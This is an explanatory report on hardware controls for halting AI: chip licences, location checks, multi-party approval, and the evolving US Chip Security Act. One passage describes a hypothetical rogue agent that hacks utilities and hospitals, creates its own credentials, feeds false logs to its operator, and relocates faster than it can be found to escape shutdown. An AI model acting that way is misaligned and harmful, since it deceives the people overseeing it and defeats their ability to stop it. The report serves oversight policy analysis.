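# Remote chip disablement and hardware controls as a way to enforce an AI halt

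## What would it mean to halt AI by switching off chips?

Remote chip disablement is a proposed way to enforce an AI halt by stopping the processors that AI runs on. A halt here can mean stopping a training run, a deployed model or AI development more widely. Disablement is a form of on-chip governance, which uses secure mechanisms on AI chips or associated hardware to enforce rules about how the chips are used. Much of the early policy work on these mechanisms was about enforcing US export controls rather than halting AI.

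### AI chips and chip security

An AI chip is a processor, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. These calculations mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of calculations at once where an ordinary processor does a few. A leading model is too large for one chip's memory, and a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips. The chips have to exchange intermediate results continually over very fast links, so they usually sit together in data centres.

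Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, with another 400,000 on the way. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Anyone who can replace it can usually change how the chip behaves, so manufacturers guard it with a root of trust, the protected part of the chip that holds its secret keys. When the chip powers up, the root of trust checks the firmware for the manufacturer's digital signature and blocks the chip from starting if it is missing.

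Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. Typically, a remote server sends the chip a fresh random number so that the chip's owner can't replay an old response. The chip returns that number with a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The server's operator then knows that the chip is genuine and has approved firmware, but not which AI model it is running.

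These parts let a manufacturer or a government do several things that the public debate often treats as one. One is location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which the chip answers a "ping" from a server at a known place, and officials use the reply to work out the maximum distance between the two. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, could require chips to have mechanisms such as location checks before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

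A usage licence is a signed, expiring authorisation without which a chip slows down or stops working. In the CNAS working paper, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, then slows down or turns off. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested a much stricter version, which Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Each data-centre chip would have to receive a keep-alive signal every minute, or the system would not operate.

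A kill switch lets someone other than a chip's user disable the chip remotely. The simplest kind disables it on command.

Only the licence and the disabling command can stop a chip. An official may learn from a location check that a chip sold to a Malaysian buyer is nowhere near Malaysia, but the chip keeps computing unless somebody ties the check to a licence or a disabling command. Geofencing does this by letting a chip work only in permitted places.

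A shutdown command has to reach the chip, so an owner who expects one can block it by taking the chip off the network. A licensed chip stops without receiving any message if its licence isn't renewed, but it keeps running until the licence expires. If the licence has a month left, that delay may be short enough when dealing with a smuggler but far too long in an emergency.

### What CNAS proposed in 2024

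The concept of on-chip governance mechanisms comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Their case starts from the weakness of export controls. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The report argues that such controls must reach very widely to be effective, which hurts American chip firms and pushes foreign customers towards suppliers outside the United States, and that even broad controls are hard to enforce.

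The later CNAS working paper describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators can take years to expose one and add it to the blacklist kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls. Once a chip had left the country, neither its exporter nor the department had a reliable way of knowing who held it.

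CNAS's report proposed enforcing the rule through a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date, and that any required licence was current. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Users would have to install security patches, because outdated firmware would block the chip.

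Aarne, Fist and Withers stressed that chips already sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary features. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a device called a Trusted Platform Module to prevent cheating. The CNAS working paper adds that some firms offered operating licences that allow remote deactivation of certain chip features.

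These examples show that the functions work in commercial use, where attempts to defeat them are likely to be less determined than in smuggling. Manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a state-backed buyer of smuggled chips could be such an attacker. The CNAS report acknowledged this gap and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to close it.

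The near-term use was export enforcement. Later uses included enforcing international agreements, or other rules, on the training and deployment of large models. For instance, a developer could give credible evidence of how much computation a training run had used. A White House executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report that amount if it exceeded a certain threshold.

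CNAS argued that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor a "back door". The chip's user would make a claim, such as how much computation or which dataset a training run used, and another party would verify it using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the processor that protects the code and data inside it. The verifier would learn whether the claim was true without seeing the user's sensitive data. The mechanisms would apply mainly to data-centre chips. Consumer GPUs would have limited versions only if they also came under export controls.

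The working paper cites the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a back door through which officials could access private data, as an example to avoid. The comparison is fair for surveillance, but privacy safeguards don't limit the power to withhold a licence. Whoever has that power can control the chip without seeing anything on it. Nvidia has since rejected kill switches in its chips outright.

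Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted the White House to issue an executive order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. They also recommended that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments", promises about future access to foreign markets for firms that built in a specified set of security features. The department might promise to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to new countries. Such promises would reward research by chip firms without spending public money.

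Commerce would also grant export licences more flexibly depending on a device's security features. The Department of Homeland Security would set up programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. Commerce and the State Department would seek common standards with countries in the supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

All this is narrower than an emergency halt. CNAS said a usage licence would be useful if, for example, a chip's owner turned out to have acquired it in violation of an export control agreement, or its user refused to take part in a legally required verification. Both examples involve someone breaking a rule, but an emergency halt might be needed for a model that has become dangerous even though its owner has followed the law.

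The same mechanism could also restrict AI training and deployment. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, pointed out that a regulator could cut off access to AI training by refusing a new licence. Fist described to Knight a protocol under which a developer could deploy a model only if it had scored above a threshold on an evaluation, such as one for safety. This still leaves open how anyone would stop a system already running.

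### Where chips fit among the ways to stop a system

By September 2026 this was being actively debated in politics. Hall recounted that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over existential risk, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the need to slow AI progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems.

Chips attract attention in this debate because they are physical, expensive and concentrated in a few places, whereas anyone who holds a model's files can copy them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The supply chain for the most advanced chips also runs through a few allied countries, so few governments would have to agree on building a control into them.

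A company that wants to stop a model on its own servers does not need a special chip. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Stopping a model is also harder when the company will not act or the model is running on hardware the company does not control.

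*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "kill switch" more broadly, for any means of rapidly interrupting an AI system that contributes to a harmful incident. It describes such means at many levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications links through which a system acts. Each level has "intervention owners", the people or organisations technically able to carry out a shutdown, who need not be the technology's developer or owner.

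An action at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut connections among many, and whoever controls the infrastructure can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. The right scope depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list address filtering, restrictions on access to the model and chip disconnections as possible responses to a criminal misusing a commercial model. An AI agent that has escaped its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once, and for more coordination among the people who control them.

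*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues that Brown University published on October 28, 2026, mainly examines whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. It arranges the possible responses in six steps of escalation, with cutting electricity last because it is the least precise and the costliest.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
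|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
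| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Officials must reach many private parties, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system reaches computers abroad |

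Their illustration shows how the early rungs can fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The model's developer has no operational control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't detect the break-ins.

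Cutting grid power to a rogue AI system might only switch it to backup power, which data-centre operators install to keep their machines running during outages. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The utility would also need an order to cut the power, and they concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic route was through the courts.

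The ladder does not include remote chip disablement, which is reasonable in a study of what authorities could do today. In December 2024, CNAS wrote that no widely deployed technology could prevent an unauthorised actor from using an AI chip after export. If chips did carry a working control, it would sit close to facility shutdown on the ladder and would avoid two of the obstacles in the table. A generator could not keep a chip running after its licence lapsed, and an unwilling operator could do so only by defeating the chip's security.

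To halt an AI system by switching off chips, officials would still need to know which chips are running it. Feldgoise and colleagues put "Where is the AI incident originating from?" first among the questions officials should answer before ordering a shutdown, and Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an agent as one way such an order could fail. A training run on 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but running a finished model takes far less computing power, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Location verification does not solve this problem, because it shows where a chip is but not what it is running.

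If officials could not identify which chips an AI agent was running on, they would have to shut down every chip in a region or product line, along with every lawful service that depended on them. If they searched for the right chips first, an agent that could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than they could find it and order a shutdown would probably escape.

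## How would the controls work, and how much AI could they stop?

Of the controls described so far, a usage licence is best suited to a halt because a chip stops working when its licence expires, even if nobody can send it a command. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, and the halt would stop more AI if more chips needed a licence.

### How a usage licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the process for one design:

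1. A circuit on the chip generates a fresh random number. The chip's owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves further use, it signs a licence for that number with a private key that only it holds.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, where the circuit checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the silicon.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
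5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the circuit shuts off the part of the chip that it controls.

The authority would also need to know which chip each number came from, and could learn that through attestation. The owner can't reuse a licence, because the next random number will be different. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner could carry the number and the licence on a storage device.

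The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a smuggler who unplugs a chip to ship it abroad loses whatever was left. But the allowance counts operations rather than days, so an owner who expects a halt could make the same licence last longer by running the chip less.

Slowing a chip down when its licence expires can be enough to leave it of little use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a RAND version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its performance, which would effectively halt a large training run.

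Putting the check in firmware would be the quickest way to introduce licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they had three fairly common features: firmware verification, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, appeared to have all three. CNAS suggested adding an early version of the check to chips bound for places where smuggling was likely. Owners of chips already in use would have to install the new firmware themselves, and those who expect a shutdown have good reason not to.

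Someone with physical access to the chip could attack a firmware check at a single point. Petrie thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design removes this single point of attack by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks its own licence and performs a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. If enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations come out wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

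The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Design work and time are larger burdens, because chip designers would have to build the blocks into a new generation of hardware. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which Petrie acknowledges may worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet to prevent leaks.

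Chip firms have already sold licences such as Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features, but the embedded off-switch still exists only as a design. Petrie reports no prototype or simulation of it. Ansari lists it among the mechanisms that require research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but nobody has a working prototype.

### Who would sign the licences

Whoever signs the licences can stop every chip that needs one. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way for governments to share that power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip, which could enforce rules about the chip's activity and produce evidence of it. A secure enclosure would protect the processor from tampering.

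To change the rules, several approvers would each sign the update with their own key. If five governments held keys, the processor could require all five signatures or a supermajority, such as four. Aarne and Petrie would also give each update a limited lifetime and keep a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

If all five governments must sign each licence renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by withholding its signature, but if all five must instead sign an order to halt, any one can keep the chips running. The first arrangement is better for an emergency, but every country would have to accept that a single rival could shut down its data centres.

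Governments would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. If the two processors' outputs didn't match, the device would lock. They warn against letting one bloc supply the only processor for another bloc's chips, because the supplier could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict those chips.

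None of these controls is close to deployment. Ansari rates multi-party approval of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four readiness levels. The approval scheme has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

### How quickly the chips would stop

Suppose an authority issues 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and then stops renewing them. One chip in thirty stops each day, so half are still running after 15 days. With 24-hour licences, half stop within 12 hours and the rest within a day. These figures assume that the chips run at a steady rate, so that an allowance of operations lasts a fixed time.

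A training run spread over 100,000 chips would lose more than 3,000 of them on the first day of a 30-day wind-down. The developer would have to find replacements, shrink the run or stop it. A finished model needs far fewer chips, so its operator could move it to the ones that expire last and keep it running for almost the whole 30 days. For a dangerous model that is already deployed, the date the last chip expires therefore matters more than the date by which half have expired.

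Shorter licences make a fault in the licensing system more harmful. If the server fails for six hours, a quarter of the chips on 24-hour licences stop, compared with fewer than 1% of those on 30-day licences. If it fails for a day, every chip on a 24-hour licence stops, whatever it was doing. Owners could protect themselves by renewing early, but their chips would then take longer to stop in a halt.

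Petrie favours licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for operators to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Even without a crisis, the system would have to issue many licences. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

### What a location check adds

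A licence lets an authority stop a chip, but the authority may first want to know where the chip is. Delay-based location verification, the "ping" check described earlier, locates the chip by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server:

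maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. An owner can add more delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) points out that a larger possible area would itself look suspicious.

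A server in Singapore could check the location of a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, by timing its reply. A five-millisecond reply would place the chip within 500 km of the server. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. This assumes that the reply comes from that chip and not from somebody who has stolen its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences rather than by its key, and the method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

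With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to disprove false claims about a cloud GPU's location. The method must also allow for bad reference data. Of 169 measuring points that responded, one had an impossibly fast reply for its registered position because its operator had registered the wrong position.

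CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, broadly assesses these checks as a way to enforce export controls. It compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation by whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls "ping-based", met all four criteria.

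The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads. It would have a certified third party run the servers, and would let companies try different approaches before BIS made any of them compulsory.

Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of the missing equipment. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

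*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system for checking chips' locations would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial" and believes that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

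One of these is precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A round-trip timing error of a third of a millisecond shifts the measured distance by that much. The check also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when a company rents it out remotely. Avellar and Grunewald add that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

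Companies are already adopting location checks, and Nvidia will require foreign firms that rent out GPUs to use its own tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. If an authority required such a check before renewing a licence, it could confine a halt to one country. To shut down a single data centre, it would still need records of which chips were inside.

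### How many chips would have the control

The location check and the firmware licence could arrive soonest, while the controls with the strongest protection would take longest.

| Control | What exists | Estimated readiness | Can it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location verification | Rudimentary prototype on the H100 | About a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald | No |
| Firmware licence | The features it needs, apparently on the H100 | Within a year, according to Petrie | Yes, but weak against physical attack |
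| Hardened security module | Some components on current chips | 18 months to four years of technical work, according to CNAS | Yes |
| Embedded off-switch | Paper design | Requires research and development, according to Ansari | Yes |
| Multi-party approval | Concept | Speculative, according to Ansari | Yes, if chips need the approval to run |

The CNAS estimate covers development by leading chip firms. Ansari cites the same report for a further four years to reach widespread deployment, but the report's summary gives no separate figure for deployment. According to the summary, developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months at best and more likely years. If firms began in December 2026, the CNAS estimate implies a hardened module would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. If deployment took another four years, it would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

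The share of computing power under control could then grow quickly. Suppose the world's total doubles every year and every new chip has the control from today. The old, uncontrolled chips would make up 50% of the total after one year, 25% after two, and about 6% after four. Growth may be faster. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, which would leave less than 4% uncontrolled after four years.

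Yet the old chips, apart from those that fail or go out of service, could still do as much computing after four years as on the first day. A developer who could train a model on them today could train the same model then, and probably a better one, because training methods improve.

Delay makes this stock larger. If total computing power doubles every year, it grows almost threefold in 18 months and sixteenfold in four years. Every chip sold while firms develop a hardened module would lack it. That is a good argument for introducing a weaker firmware licence early, even if a determined state could defeat it.

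### What could keep running

Many uncontrolled chips are already beyond the reach of US officials. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. A new licensing rule would not affect these chips. Aarne and Petrie say an international system would need a registry of AI chips that lack the control, and oversight to stop anyone stockpiling them in unregistered data centres.

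Chips made outside the system are a separate problem, because a few allied governments can get the control built in only while production stays concentrated. As of 2023, three companies dominated the production of advanced processors: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Ansari warns that the time left to do this is shrinking, and that the strongest mechanisms may take about that long to develop. A Chinese firm manufacturing at home would include a foreign-approved licence only if the Chinese government agreed. A halt that covered China would therefore need either China's consent or a rule that Chinese engineers had helped design and could verify.

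Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites the growing grey market in chips, which counts heavily against export controls but less against licences, since a smuggled chip is of little use without a licence. It also cites developers adapting their algorithms to need less hardware, which counts against both.

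Tampering would matter mainly at scale. Petrie's main aim is to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a state that possesses the chips is a more ambitious goal. Ansari argues that the standard should be hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. That standard works for a treaty with regular inspections, because inspectors would find a violation and other countries could respond. In an emergency, the evidence might arrive after the model had done its damage.

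A small number of unlocked or unregistered chips could be enough to run a finished model. If one copy needs 16 H100s, the chips smuggled, by Epoch AI's median estimate, could run about 41,000 copies, in groups small enough to fit in ordinary server rooms. A training run on 100,000 H100s would need about 15% of those chips working closely together, which is much harder to arrange in secret. Decentralised training may make secret training easier. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds.

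Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably get small amounts of computing power outside the system. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they expect to pose the greatest risks to international security. That is plausible for models developers have not yet trained, but less so for a powerful model whose files someone has already copied.

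## Do the bills before Congress provide for an off switch in chips?

None of the chip bills close to passing in December 2026 would require an off switch, as far as published texts and press reports show. The Chip Security Act, which comes nearest to putting a new legal control on AI chips, would have the US Commerce Department require a reliable way to verify whether exported chips had ended up in places such as China. The first versions also called for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work, but the House sponsor's text no longer included it by June 2026. The bill has never covered chips in American data centres.

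### The May 2025 bills

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan sponsored a nearly identical House bill of the same name that month. Both bills gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they are exported, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. Licensed exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly of credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.

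Location verification was the "primary" requirement. Within a year, the Secretary would also have to study possible "secondary" mechanisms, some of which came much closer to an off switch. The study had to cover "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was being used for, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Both bills contained that second phrase without defining it, and the wording is broad enough to include either slowing a smuggled chip down or switching it off.

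If the Secretary judged a mechanism appropriate, the bills required the Secretary to impose it on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. A disabling mechanism could therefore have become compulsory about three years after enactment. The Secretary could choose mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective, a standard broad enough to include a halt agreed with other governments.

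### How the later drafts changed

A draft substitute for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, doubled the first deadline to one year. It also listed three ways to comply. A chip's owner could accept periodic on-site audits, or an American company could certify that it still controlled all its chips. The third option was the "ping" check, and the Secretary could approve others.

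Under that list, an exporter could comply without changing the chip. This matters for a later halt because engineers could build a licence on top of a location check in firmware, whereas an auditor's visit adds nothing to the chip that they could use.

The draft is a marked-up copy in which old and new wording run together, but it appears to delete both workload verification and the study of modified functionality. It also adds a clause about kill switches and geofencing, and changes one of the study's purposes from preventing, hindering and detecting unauthorised use to detecting diversion, the movement of chips to forbidden places or users.

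The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compared it with the May 2025 text and found that the study of further mechanisms had moved from one year after enactment to two. The Secretary "may" now require what the study recommends, where the earlier text had "shall". Rehman, who has no legal training, estimated that better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objected that the audits were only "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits.

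Huizenga then offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, loosened the chip bill's requirements again. The committee's version required the final rule to make companies report to BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, whereas under the June text the rule "may include" that duty.

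| Version | First requirement due | Ways to comply | Further mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | 180 days | Location verification | Study includes modifying smuggled chips; Secretary must require what is appropriate |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Audit, company certification, ping or another approved method | Study apparently drops modification; Secretary must still require what is appropriate |
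| March 2026 committee version | One year | Similar choice, made by the Commerce Department | Secretary may require them |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | Similar choice | Study omits modification; Secretary may require them |

The June amendment would start with an assessment of which mechanisms are feasible and what they would cost. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report by late July 2027 and proposed regulations by late September. The first requirement and the final rule would be due at the end of December 2027. If the study of enhancements then took the full two years, the Secretary would have until the end of 2030 to require any of them. By the CNAS estimate, chip firms that began work now could have a hardened security module ready by then.

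The amendment also contains an incentive much like the one CNAS proposed in 2024. The Secretary's report would recommend ways to loosen export controls on chips with the mechanisms. But the Secretary could waive the requirements altogether if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and existing export powers had not dealt with competition from uncontrolled foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

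### What the kill-switch clause does

The clause in the June amendment is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to read the rest of a law. It begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and lists six things. The first is to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity.

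Because the amendment uses the verb "direct", the Act cannot be read as obliging the Secretary to put kill switches in chips. But the amendment does not ban the Secretary from requiring them, which would take wording such as "the Secretary may not require a kill switch". It also does not stop a manufacturer from building one voluntarily.

Some supporters describe the clause as stronger than it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page rebutting criticisms of the bill, responds to the charge that the bill requires a kill switch by claiming that it "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The page then quotes the clause, which only limits what the bill may be read as requiring. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged the House committee to vote for the bill, told members that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.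 Both are right that the bill does not require a kill switch, but the clause's wording neither bans one nor guarantees that required mechanisms will not affect how chips function.

The first requirement would hardly help a future Secretary who wanted an off switch, because it calls for a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has been diverted, and a kill switch does not do that. The power to require enhancements two years later is broader. The study behind it must examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and a usage licence is such a method. The Secretary could study one and then try to require it, arguing that the Act permits this without directing it.

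A chip company could reasonably answer that the enhancements are supposed to improve existing mechanisms, which are there to detect diversion. It could also point out that Congress specifically said it was not asking for kill switches and told the Secretary to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks. A judge might well agree, but without an express ban, the company would have to argue about what Congress intended.

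Another item in the same list preserves the government's other enforcement powers. If existing export law lets the Commerce Department make a disabling mechanism a condition of an export licence, the Act would not change that power.

Even if the Secretary required a disabling mechanism, the amendment has no provision on who could order a chip to stop, on what evidence, or how an owner could appeal. Under the present text, a chip keeps running when a check fails. A company may have to report the failure, BIS may investigate, and anyone who broke the rules faces penalties under export law.

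### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 to advance the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military.

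Its sponsors then looked for a larger bill to carry it. The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, was the obvious choice because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On July 15, *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cited multiple sources who expected the Chip Security Act and two other bills to be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill put forward by the senators in charge of it. The White House had not yet taken a public position on any of the three.

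China objected within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Democrats had voted on July 14 against opening debate on the Senate's defence bill, because of its cost and their opposition to the war in Iran. The House approved its own defence bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, the Senate's bill had still passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

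Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last reported obstacle to the chip bills. He signalled support for them for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which relayed a Politico report. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the combined defence bill, which Bloomberg expected to come out within days.

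Until negotiators release that text, the June amendment is only a guide to what Congress may pass. The reports suggest that the final text keeps the main choice, between a check in the chip and audits, since Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, described the aim: "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The kill-switch clause is the first thing to check in the final text, because changing "direct" to "permit" would bring it close to the ban that supporters describe.

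The other two bills control sales and, as reported, neither would require a control inside a chip. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American firms from selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese firms that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

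### Chips in American data centres

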